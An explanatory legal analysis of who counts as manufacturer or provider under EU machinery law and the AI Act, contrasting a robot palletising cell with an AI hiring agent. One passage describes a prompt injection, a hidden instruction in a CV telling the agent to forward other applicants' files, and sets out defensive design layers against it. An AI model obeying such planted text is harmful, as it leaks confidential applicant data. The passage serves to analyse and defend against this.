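An integrator that delivers a finished palletising cell under its own name is the manufacturer, and so is a food company whose engineers do the whole job themselves. Responsibility is harder to assign when the work is divided. If a food company instead buys the arm and the conveyors itself, pays an engineering firm by the hour to connect them, and hires an electrician for the light curtain, each of the three could honestly believe that another is responsible for the whole.

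Pilz's *What do we mean by an assembly of machinery?*, a guide to the directive, gives the usual answer that the manufacturer is the person who builds the assembly or has it built. This may be the maker of one of the machines or the company that will operate them. Pilz advises the parties to specify the manufacturer in the contract, because otherwise the operator will be considered the manufacturer. Without such a clause, the food company in this example has to assess the interfaces, write the instructions and sign the declaration.

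This default can put the duty on the party least able to carry it out, since a food company may never have assessed a machine before. But it ensures that one of the three firms has the duty, and it gives the customer a strong reason to ask about the declaration before signing the contract. The parties probably could not use the contract to assign the manufacturer's role to a firm that only delivered the conveyor, because the regulation defines the manufacturer by what a company makes and whose name is on it.

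### Changing the machine later

Factories alter their machines for decades after the integrator has finished its work. Under the regulation, a person who makes a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer and must assess the modified machine, declare its conformity and take sole responsibility for it.

A change has to meet several conditions at once to count:

- Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine is already on the market or in service.
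- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires one of two kinds of new protection. Either someone must add guards or protective devices that in turn require a change to the existing safety control system, or someone must take additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Suppose the food company, two years after the handover, wants pallets to leave the cell on both sides. It cuts a second exit in the fence. People can now reach the arm from a direction the integrator never considered, which creates a new hazard. The company therefore installs another light curtain and reprograms the safety controller to respond to it. This is a substantial modification, which makes the food company a manufacturer.

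Programming a new stacking pattern for the same boxes is not a substantial modification if the integrator's handbook allows for new patterns and the arm stays within its speed and reach limits, because the integrator planned for that change. Replacing a worn motor with an identical one doesn't count either, since the European Union's recitals exclude repairs and maintenance that don't affect the machine's compliance.

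The case is harder if the food company wants to stack 18 kg boxes in a cell meant for 12 kg. The arm would take longer to stop, so the light curtain would have to stand further away. The integrator did not plan for this change, and it increases a risk. But the food company would only be moving an existing curtain. On a literal reading, nobody has added a protective device, so unless the safety controller also needs changing, the modification may not be substantial, even though a worker could lose an arm if the curtain stayed in its old place. The food company would then have no duty to make a new declaration, and the workers' protection would depend on national rules about using machines at work. The food company might also argue that heavier boxes are easy to predict and that the integrator should have allowed for them as foreseeable misuse.

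When a modification affects the safety of one machine in an assembly, the person who made it becomes the manufacturer of that machine only, not of the whole line, provided the risk assessment shows that the other machines are unaffected. According to the recitals, repeating tests on those machines would be an unnecessary burden. A private person who modifies a machine for their own use is exempt. The rule is stricter for importers and distributors, who become the manufacturer if they modify a product in any way that might affect its compliance.

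The same rule covers software updates because it includes changes made by "physical or digital means." The European Union expects the original risk assessment to cover software updates that the manufacturer already foresees when it sells the machine. An integrator can therefore choose which future updates to take responsibility for. If it plans for an update and assesses it in advance, the update is not a substantial modification, and the integrator remains responsible for it.

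### Machines that learn

The regulation also has rules for machines whose behaviour changes through learning. These rules predate the 2026 amendment and are strictest for learning systems that protect people.

The list of categories that may need a notified body has two parts. For most items in Part B, including light curtains and other devices that detect people, the maker can do its own assessment if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Part A has no such exception. It includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", as well as machines with such a system built in to perform a safety function. For those machines, the notified body has to assess only the learning system.

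In the recitals, the European Union attributes the stricter treatment to the systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data, all of which could make harm more likely or more severe. The regulation's general criteria for putting a dangerous category in Part A include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of a new technology, so lawmakers treated difficulty in assessing a technology as a reason to require an outside assessor.

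Suppose the palletising cell's integrator wants to replace the light curtain with a camera and a model that recognises people and stops the arm. Its duties depend on where the system comes from and what it does:

- If the integrator buys a self-learning detector that a notified body has already assessed, it does not need a second certificate just because it has built the detector into the cell. It still has to work out where the camera goes, how long the arm takes to stop and what happens when a pallet blocks the view.
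- If it develops a self-learning detector for this one cell, a notified body has to assess the detector. One available procedure is for the body to examine and test the individual product.
- If the model only decides where on the pallet each box should go, it has no safety function, and the integrator needs no notified body.

Most people-detecting models learn from images during development, and the developer then freezes them so they no longer change in use. It is unclear whether the rule applies to these models. According to the recitals, it does not apply to software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen model can't evolve any further, which suggests that it is exempt. But nobody programmed it in the ordinary sense, and it is as opaque as a model that continues to learn. The AI subgroup of the new guide's editorial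 group may propose a non-binding answer.

Learning systems must also meet design requirements, whether or not they protect people. If the stacking software keeps improving its patterns in use, the integrator must design the controls so that the arm never acts outside its defined task and movement space. Neither the software nor an operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during a learning phase, and someone must be able to correct the machine at all times. If software performs a safety function in such a machine, the system must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. The risk assessment must include hazards that the integrator can foresee from how the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve.

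Technical standards do not yet fully cover these rules. At the April 2026 meeting, the European Commission reported that a review of around 670 standards was nearly complete, and that it would add restrictions where a standard did not cover new requirements such as those on AI. An integrator with a self-learning safety function must therefore satisfy a notified body while there is little agreed detail on how to do so. Manufacturers had also asked for a delay to the regulation's cybersecurity rules, but the Commission did not foresee one.

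### What changed on 27 July 2026

When an integrator put AI into a safety function, the machinery rules applied to the machine, and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would have applied directly to the AI inside it. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and removed most of that overlap.

An amendment to the AI Act moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the act's annex of EU product laws. For products under Section A laws, companies have to meet the act's high-risk requirements as well as the product law. For products in Section B, only a few articles of the act apply, and lawmakers put the requirements into the product law instead. Machinery law will therefore set the duties for high-risk AI in machinery. The AI Act still determines which AI in a product is high-risk, because the amended text, available in the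 Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps the article that determines this.

The European Commission has yet to write those duties, which will be additions to the regulation's essential health and safety requirements and must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the AI Act's provisions on matters such as risk management, data quality, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online guide to the amendment, the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in products begin to apply on the same date, so the move does not in itself postpone the requirements. Until machinery standards for AI exist, an integrator can follow the AI Act's harmonised standards, once they are available, and authorities will presume that the high-risk AI in its machine complies.

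In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, expects manufacturers to need one conformity assessment where they might have needed two. It adds that how well the new arrangement works will depend on what the Commission writes. The Commission must keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act but doesn't have to copy the act's wording.

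Few machines are likely to be affected at first. EU machinery law applies in Northern Ireland, so its Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) reproduces a UK government memorandum that sets out two conditions. The AI must serve as a safety component, and the machine or component must belong to a category for which the regulation provides third-party assessment, even if its maker can avoid that assessment by following standards. The amendment also clarifies that AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people.

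By this measure, a camera system sold to detect people is high-risk if it relies on AI. This appears to hold even if its model is frozen, because devices that detect people are on the regulation's list. Software that only chooses stacking patterns is not high-risk. The AI Act still applies directly to the hiring agent, which has nothing to do with machinery.

The move could leave integrators with less help from their suppliers. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies it with an AI model or tool must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Article 25 no longer applies to high-risk AI in machinery, and the Commission is not required to carry it over. Machinery law requires the maker of a robot arm to supply assembly instructions and a declaration. But it imposes no such duty on the supplier of a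 general-purpose AI model, which is neither partly completed machinery nor a component designed for a safety function. An integrator who builds a people detector on such a model is as responsible for the finished machine as one who buys in a robot arm, but may have to negotiate for the kind of information that the arm's maker must provide.

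## When the EU AI Act treats an integrator as the provider

Under the AI Act, the duties of the company that assembled the hiring agent depend on whether the company is the provider of an AI system and whether that system is high-risk. A provider of a high-risk system has duties much like those of the company that signs for a robot cell, while other providers have very few.

### The name on the product

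Most integrators become providers under the act's basic definition in Article 3(3), which Springlex's *Article 16 Obligations of providers of high-risk AI systems* reproduces. Whether an integrator qualifies usually depends on whose name is on the product, and it makes no difference whether customers pay.

The software company behind the hiring agent meets this test. It chose the parts, wrote the agent's instructions and sells the result under its own brand. It did not train the model, but the act distinguishes models from systems, and the two can have different providers. Little has to be added to a model to make it a system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) quotes the European Commission's view that an agent is an AI system because it will usually have some form of interface.

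Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so an employer whose IT staff assemble an agent for its own recruiters is both a provider and a deployer. The definition of provider also covers an employer that pays a contractor to build an agent and then runs it under the employer's name. The contractor may not be a provider in that case, because its name doesn't appear on the system.

### When the system is high-risk

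Article 6 of the act classifies two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is AI systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, where the product law requires an outside assessment. The second is systems intended for the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The entry on recruitment includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, both of which the hiring agent does.

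A provider can claim an exemption if its Annex III system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only prepares material for a person's assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that the provider makes this judgement itself and that a national authority can overrule it. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. A tool that only converts CVs into a common file format might qualify. The hiring agent would not, because the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and scoring applicants on their suitability for a job is profiling.

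In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission also tries to close two ways around the high-risk classification. An integrator might require a recruiter to confirm every rejection. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft gives such human involvement no weight in the classification, though the act requires it for other reasons. An integrator might instead split the agent into small modules, each too limited to count as high-risk. Enzai, which sells AI governance software, quotes the draft as treating the combination as "a single AI system". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

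### Taking over the role from another company

A company can also become the provider of a system that somebody else built. The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online copy of the provision as amended in July 2026, lists three events that have this effect:

- A company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- A company makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system is still high-risk afterwards.
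- A company changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose assistant, in a way that makes it high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, though it may have to help the new provider. An employer could trigger the rule about names just by putting its own brand on a hiring agent it bought and runs on its careers page. But Article 25 lets the parties agree by contract that the obligations stay with the vendor. It mentions a contract only for rebranding, not for the other events.

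The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed. This definition is wider than the one in machinery law, which also requires that the change create a need for certain new protective measures. The food company that starts stacking 18 kg boxes in a cell designed for 12 kg might fall outside the machinery definition, but an employer that uses a hiring system beyond its assessed limits would be less likely to fall outside the AI Act's definition.

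CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department later uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. The retailer has probably made a substantial modification and so become a provider. Smaller changes are harder to classify, such as using the system for all vacancies, retraining it periodically on the latest twelve months of applications, or lowering the shortlist cut-off on a settings page that the vendor supplied. Even routine retraining could alter how well the system performs for different groups of applicants. The vendor could also replace the foundation model with a newer version, which may change the system's accuracy more than anything the retailer does.

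If the vendor's initial assessment covered every kind of vacancy and a range of cut-offs, those changes are planned and the vendor remains responsible. If it covered only one narrow use, the vendor's customers can become providers without noticing. The vendor faces the same choice as the machinery integrator who decides which future software updates to assess in advance. A series of small updates could also escape the rule because each one is minor, so CERRE suggests that regulators consider checking periodically whether such updates together amount to a substantial modification.

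Article 25(3) covers high-risk AI systems that are safety components of certain regulated products. The product's manufacturer is the provider of the AI system if the system goes on the market with the product under the manufacturer's name, or goes into service under that name after the product is on the market. For example, a lift maker that buys an AI system to detect people in the doorway and sells it as part of the lift has the provider's duties, even though another company trained the detector. Since the July 2026 amendment, this rule no longer covers robot cells.

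### A general assistant that ends up in hiring

Many companies without a hiring tool license a chat assistant for general office work, and somebody in HR starts using it for hiring.

CERRE compares two ways this can happen. In one, the company builds a small tool on top of the assistant. The tool inserts a job description and a batch of CVs into a prepared prompt and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Nobody has changed the assistant technically, but its purpose is now recruitment, so the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. In the other, the company gives every employee access to the assistant. HR staff still rank candidates themselves, but they use it to summarise CVs, and some use it to compare candidates' skills and experience.

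CERRE finds it unclear whether this everyday use is enough to make the company a provider. If it is, many ordinary employers and universities become providers of high-risk systems, which CERRE thinks would conflict with the act's aim of matching duties to risk. The answer may also need to be different for summaries and comparisons. A recruiter who relies on the assistant's comparison without reading the CVs has let it determine which differences between candidates matter.

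The outcome also depends on what the assistant's vendor has written about it. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a vendor that presents its assistant as suitable for almost anything, and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, has put a high-risk system on the market. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows recruiters using the product.

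Read together with Article 25, the draft has an odd consequence. The rule about changing a system's purpose applies only if the system was not already high-risk:

| What the vendor wrote | Status of the assistant | Provider when an employer turns it to hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Presents it as useful for everything, with no consistent exclusion | High-risk from the start | The vendor; the employer is a deployer |
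| Clearly excludes hiring in all its materials | Not high-risk until the employer changes its purpose | The employer |

A vendor can therefore shift the provider's duties to its customers by careful drafting, and has good reason to. In the second case it may not have to give the employer its technical documentation. An HR department that overlooked the exclusion would then have to produce a conformity assessment for a system it did not build and cannot inspect. Machinery law can also leave the duty with a customer badly placed to carry it out, but the food company that buys an arm and a conveyor at least knows it is having a machine built.

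The draft may still change, since the Commission took comments on it until 23 July 2026. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which are meant to explain with examples when each of the three events occurs.

### A company that fine-tunes the model

An integrator may also adapt the model itself. For example, the hiring agent's maker could fine-tune a downloaded model on past applications to recognise good candidates more reliably. The company is already the provider of the hiring system, and changing the model might also make it the provider of a new general-purpose model, with the separate duties of a model developer.

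The act does not settle when modifying a model makes a company a model provider, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), so the Commission proposed a test in guidelines of July 2025. A company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original model. The Commission measures this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

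An example shows how high that threshold is. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, that gives

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

One third of this is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The integrator fine-tunes the model on 50,000 past applications of 2,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 300 million tokens:

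6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁸) = 1.26 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The company would need to do about 17,000 times as much fine-tuning to cross the threshold.

Developers often keep their training figures secret. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the guidelines set a fixed limit instead. For a model with systemic risk, the act's category for the most capable models, the limit is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is one third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The fixed limit can be much stricter than the real threshold. In the example, it would be more than 60 times lower, though the hiring company would still be about 260 times below it.

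Few integrators will reach these limits, as the European Commission intends. A company that does has to document only the changes it made and the new training data.

The test's weakness is that computation measures the amount of training but not its effect. If the company's past recruiters favoured men, a few hours of fine-tuning on their decisions could teach the model to do the same. The hiring agent's maker has to deal with that bias anyway, as provider of the system. But a firm that fine-tunes a model to score CVs and sells only the model, for others to build into products, appears to be the provider of neither the model nor the system. It would mostly have only a supplier's duty to agree with its customers on what information and help it gives them.

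### What the provider of a high-risk system has to do

Much of the work would be familiar to the palletising cell's integrator, because lawmakers modelled the high-risk rules on EU product safety law. Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) describes a risk management step in which the provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then estimates how serious they are in intended use and in foreseeable misuse. The act also sets a fixed order for dealing with these risks, similar to the one in ISO 12100. The provider removes or reduces them through design as far as is technically feasible, then adds controls for what remains, then informs and, where appropriate, trains the deployer.

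| | Integrator of a robot cell | Provider of a high-risk AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Limits of the cell, including foreseeable misuse | Intended purpose, including foreseeable misuse |
| Harms considered | Mainly injury and ill health | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Inputs to check | Suppliers' figures, such as stopping times | Training, validation and test data, which must be relevant and representative |
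| Records while in use | Safety-related decisions of self-learning controls, for a year | Automatic logs, for at least six months |
| Human control | Emergency stop, reset button outside the fence | Design that lets people understand, override and stop the system |
| Testing | Measurements on the finished cell | Tests against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
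| Sign-off | Usually self-assessment, then declaration of conformity and CE mark | Usually self-assessment for Annex III uses, then declaration, CE mark and entry in an EU database |
| After the sale | Correct, withdraw or recall an unsafe cell | The same, plus a monitoring plan and reports of serious incidents |

The law firm Taylor Wessing says logs must be kept for at least six months, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 16* reproduces the duties on declarations, CE marking and registration. Providers of hiring systems assess those systems themselves, without a notified body.

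A hidden instruction in a CV for the agent to forward other people's applications is a foreseeable misuse. The integrator could address it in the design by limiting the email connector to replying to the applicant whose file is open. It could add a control that holds any message with an attachment until a recruiter approves it. Its instructions could warn the employer not to connect a shared mailbox that holds other confidential mail. Each layer has the same weakness as its counterpart in the factory. For example, a hurried recruiter may approve messages without reading them.

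The ranking is harder to assess. The integrator could send the agent pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether the ranks differ, but there is no agreed limit on how large the gap between two groups of applicants can be. By contrast, a robot integrator who measures 600 mm between the light curtain and the danger zone, where the formula requires 608 mm, knows that the cell fails. Article 15 of the act calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider chooses the metrics and thresholds.

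Harmonised standards are supposed to supply some of this detail. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025 and then extended it to August 2025, but the standards bodies missed both dates, according to European Parliament Research. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. A quality management standard helps a company organise its checks, but it does not specify what result the hiring agent's CV test should produce.

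A robot integrator does most of the risk assessment before handover and is finished unless something goes wrong or somebody changes the cell. The AI provider has to keep updating its assessment with what it learns from monitoring for as long as the system is in use. This suits software that changes every few weeks, but it also means that the provider needs information from the employer for years after the sale.

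### How little applies to everything else

An integrator that builds an agent to answer customers' complaints and issue refunds, or to pay a firm's invoices, is a provider under the AI Act. Because neither use is in Annex III, the act does not require the integrator to assess the agent's risks, keep logs or test anything, though the act's bans on certain practices still apply. Machinery law, by contrast, requires manufacturers to assess the risks of even harmless machines.

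The remaining obligations are mainly the transparency rules in Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026 (Daws, 2026, *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* sets out the main duties. Providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and put machine-readable marks on content the system generates. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, AI-written publications on matters of public interest, and the use of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits. The marking duty does not cover systems that only help with standard editing, and providers of some systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with it.

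These duties help customers who want to know whether a person wrote the reply, but they don't address an agent that refunds the wrong customer or pays a forged invoice. For those errors, the integrator is bound by its contracts and general law, much as American robot integrators are where no specific safety regulation exists. An agent that can move money may do more damage than some systems on the Annex III list. The gap exists because the act sorts systems by field of use rather than by what they can do.

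### Dates and supervisors

The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. In December 2026, the hiring agent's maker must already ensure that applicants know an AI system is writing to them. The AI Act does not yet require it to check whether the ranking is fair, though discrimination and data protection law already apply. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, systems on the market before a cut-off date come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

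Who supervises an integrator depends on whose model it uses. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, is the sole supervisor of a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its general-purpose model, according to the Commission's *Article 75*, as amended in 2026. The AI Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure.

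A national market surveillance authority normally supervises an independent integrator who builds on another company's model. Two hiring agents that do the same job with the same model could therefore have different supervisors if the model developer made one and a customer of the developer made the other. A national authority that investigates the customer's agent may need information about the model that the customer doesn't have. If the authority cannot get it after all appropriate efforts, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

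### Agents without a fixed purpose

The provider rules work best when somebody has decided in advance what the system is for. Robot integrators do this when they write down the limits of a robot cell. The vendor of an office agent may not have written down any such limits. Its product might have access to a company's mailboxes, calendars and files, and do whatever staff ask.

A manager could tell this agent to fill a vacancy in the warehouse. The agent finds the applications in a mailbox, discards half of them and invites six people to interviews. Nobody sold it as a hiring tool or set it up as one. CERRE concludes that the rule on changing a system's purpose is not well suited to such cases, because the purpose emerges from the agent's own behaviour, not from an operator's choice.

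There are two obvious candidates for the provider's role. Under the draft guidelines, the provider would often be the vendor, since a vendor that presents its agent as able to do anything has not excluded its use in hiring. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the draft's clarity on this point. The vendor has the engineers, and it could restrict the product. But it would have to assess hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and every other listed use that the agent could plausibly perform, for customers whose circumstances it doesn't know. Most vendors would probably exclude all these uses in writing instead.

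The employer, which knows the job and the applicants, would then be the other possible provider. But a provider has to complete the conformity assessment before the system goes into service, and here the high-risk use began in the middle of a task, when the agent opened a folder of CVs. The employer could have carried out the assessment in time only by anticipating the request.

A written exclusion would mean more if the vendor also built it into the product. CERRE wants guidance on whether vendors should have to back up such restrictions with technical safeguards. Machinery law offers a model by requiring the maker of a learning machine to keep it within a defined task and movement space. An office agent could likewise ask for authorisation before it sorts applicants. Software can recognise a request to rank CVs fairly easily, but it would have more trouble with a request to find out which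 of the people who wrote in last week are worth a phone call.

Identifying the provider would not settle how to test the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that accuracy requires a standard for right and wrong answers, which exists for image recognition but not for many tasks given to agents, such as allocating scarce housing assistance while balancing efficiency, fairness and local priorities. The act also requires consistent performance. Gardhouse and colleagues describe experiments in which Anthropic's Claude model ran an office vending machine. An improved version did much better than the first at Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. These were models from 2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable, but an integrator still cannot assume that a result from one workplace will hold in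 another.

Responsibility is also unclear when several systems work together. CERRE describes a hospital that connects four high-risk systems from four vendors. One scores each patient's surgical risk, and others use that score to recommend anaesthetic doses and set the sensitivity of ward alarms. The vendor of the scoring system then recalibrates it on newer patients. The update makes the scores more accurate and follows a plan the vendor declared in advance, so it is not a substantial modification. But the alarm system now receives scores on a scale its vendor never tested, and it may miss patients who are getting worse.

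Under the German tests for machinery, linked machines count as one machine if a fault in one can make another dangerous to people, and by default the operator has to sign the declaration of conformity for the whole. The AI Act has no equivalent rule. The Commission's draft would treat connected systems as one when deciding whether they are high-risk, but it does not identify the provider of the combined system. Each vendor in the hospital has assessed its own system, but nobody has to assess the connections between the systems unless the hospital counts as the provider of the whole.

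## What information passes between the model developer and the integrator

The palletising cell's integrator can work out where to put the light curtain because the makers of the arm and the curtain publish their stopping and response times. The hiring agent's integrator needs comparable facts about its foundation model, such as how often the model obeys an instruction hidden in a CV, or how far an applicant's rank moves when only the name changes. The integrator can measure some of these itself, but it rents the model and cannot look inside it, so it depends on the model developer for much of the rest.

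Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the developer cannot fully anticipate the risks of a particular agent either. Information therefore has to pass in both directions, and European law has separate rules for each.

### What every model developer must supply

Since 2 August 2025, a company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market has had to supply documentation to the firms that intend to build on it. Under Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the documentation must give those firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own obligations. This applies whatever the integrator builds, so the maker of a refund agent, which the act otherwise barely regulates, is entitled to the same documentation as the maker of the hiring agent.

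The documentation must also contain certain minimum items, which the European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out:

- the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of AI system it can go into, and the acceptable use policy
- the release date, methods of distribution and licence
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- how the model interacts with other hardware and software, and the technical means an integrator needs to connect it
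- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the developer curated it

These items do not include test results or known failures. Article 53 requires the developer to record how it tested the model and what the evaluations showed, but in a separate file that goes to the AI Office and national authorities only on request. Officials can therefore obtain results that the integrator, who has to make the product safe, may never see.

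A voluntary code of practice from 2025 lists what developers should hand over, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the act. Its transparency chapter, in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), includes a template called the *Model Documentation Form*, with boxes beside each field showing whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or integrators.

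| Field | For integrators? | Use in finding the hiring agent's hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, versions, dates, and any earlier models it derives from | Yes | Lets the integrator check whether an older model's known flaws carry over |
| Intended or restricted uses, and suitable or unsuitable kinds of system | Yes | May show that the developer never planned for recruitment |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | Yes | Shows when a long batch of CVs will not fit |
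| Technical means, hardware and software for integration | Yes | Mostly helps to get the model running |
| Architecture, rough size, licence type | Yes | Very little |
| Type and origin of training data, and how the developer cleaned it | Yes | A hint of possible bias, without a measurement |
| Subject areas, regions and languages in the data | No | Would show whether some applicants' CVs are unlike anything in training |
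| Measures to detect bias and unsuitable data | No | Would show which biases the developer looked for |
| Computation used in training | No | None, but it would settle whether fine-tuning makes the integrator a model provider |

The fields on intended uses are probably the most helpful, though the developer may choose to list either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts. If it lists only customer support and translation as intended uses, the hiring agent's maker learns that the developer didn't plan for recruitment, but not what goes wrong there. The recommended lengths of the text fields meant for integrators add up to only about 1,100 words.

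Secrecy is a weak reason to omit the bias measures, since the recommended answer is a general description of 200 words. The Commission can amend Annex XII without a new law, so it could add items such as error rates or known limitations.

Signatories of the code promise to give integrators, on request, the additional information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the act. They must answer within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The hiring agent's maker could use this promise to request results on bias in ranking tasks. But the promise allows for the protection of trade secrets, and it binds only companies that signed. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025).

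Article 53 also applies to Meta. The European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026, although developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025. An integrator who thinks the documentation is inadequate can complain to the AI Office under Article 89 of the act. A quick fine is unlikely, because the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with developers and expects to use its formal powers when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

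### What more a high-risk provider can demand

Article 25 of the AI Act gives the provider of a high-risk system a stronger claim to information. The form of that claim depends on whether the provider started from someone else's finished system or from a component.

An employer that turns a general office assistant into a tool for ranking applicants becomes the tool's provider, and Article 25(2) requires the assistant's vendor to cooperate closely with the employer. Since the July 2026 amendment, that duty expressly includes, where relevant, supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing "known limitations and failure modes", and giving targeted technical access for testing and validation. This list is much closer than Annex XII to what a risk assessor needs. If the vendor has found that the assistant favours applicants whose CVs repeat the job advertisement's wording,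 it has to tell the employer.

Article 25(4) applies to the hiring agent's integrator because it started from a model, a framework and an email connector rather than taking over a finished system. The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply it must specify in a written agreement what information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider will receive. The amendment added AI models to the list of supplies, which made clear that the rule covers model developers. The agreement must give the provider what it needs "to fully comply" with the act, judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art. But the article does not list what the agreement must contain, so the integrator has to negotiate for the information about failure modes and the testing access that Article 25(2) would have entitled it to.

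The law firm A&O Shearman noted in June 2026 that the revised wording emerged only in the final negotiations and was in none of the institutions' earlier positions. The amending law's recitals do not explain the wording, so the Commission's planned guidelines on Article 25 will have to.

The Digital Omnibus on AI also made breaches of both paragraphs punishable under Article 99(4), which sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for smaller companies. Since both sides have to conclude the agreement, an integrator with five employees may be in breach if a large developer refuses to negotiate. The fine also may not cover every supplier, since it applies to "providers and operators". A model developer is the provider of its model, but the maker of an email connector with no AI in it may be neither.

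The AI Office may draw up voluntary model terms for these agreements, which would help small integrators most. However, the sentence that allows this mentions suppliers of tools, services, components and processes, but not AI models. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* are instead meant to help public bodies buy AI systems.

When an integrator rents a model from a cloud company that did not train it, the host is the supplier that signs the contract, but the developer has the knowledge about the model. According to CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), real chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the act.

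Article 25 takes effect with the other high-risk duties in December 2027. Until then, the hiring agent's maker can rely only on Article 53 and its contracts to get information from the model developer.

### Exemptions and trade secrets

A vendor can avoid the whole of Article 25(2) by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Machinery law gives the maker of a robot arm no such exemption. A company that never meant its product for hiring can reasonably argue that it should not have to help every customer who ignores the restriction. But the exemption lets vendors withhold information in the cases where the product is furthest from its intended use and the new provider knows least.

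Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a vendor that disclaims high-risk uses remains the provider if its other materials point to such uses. A disclaimer also does not exempt a model developer from the written agreement required by Article 25(4).

Open-source suppliers have two different exemptions. One, in Article 53(2), frees a model's developer from the documentation duty if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the parameters, architecture and usage information. The European Commission adds that the developer must not charge for the model. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The 70-billion-parameter model in the fine-tuning example falls below that threshold, so its developer would normally be exempt.

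Article 25(4) exempts the makers of free and open-source tools, services, processes and components other than general-purpose models. The hiring agent's framework is therefore outside the rule, and its maintainers owe the company nothing under it. If the company also replaced its rented model with a downloaded one, it would, on a literal reading, need a written agreement with a developer that may not know the company exists. The download comes with a written licence, but the licence normally disclaims all responsibility and offers no assistance. The Commission would need to clarify in its guidelines whether such a licence is enough.

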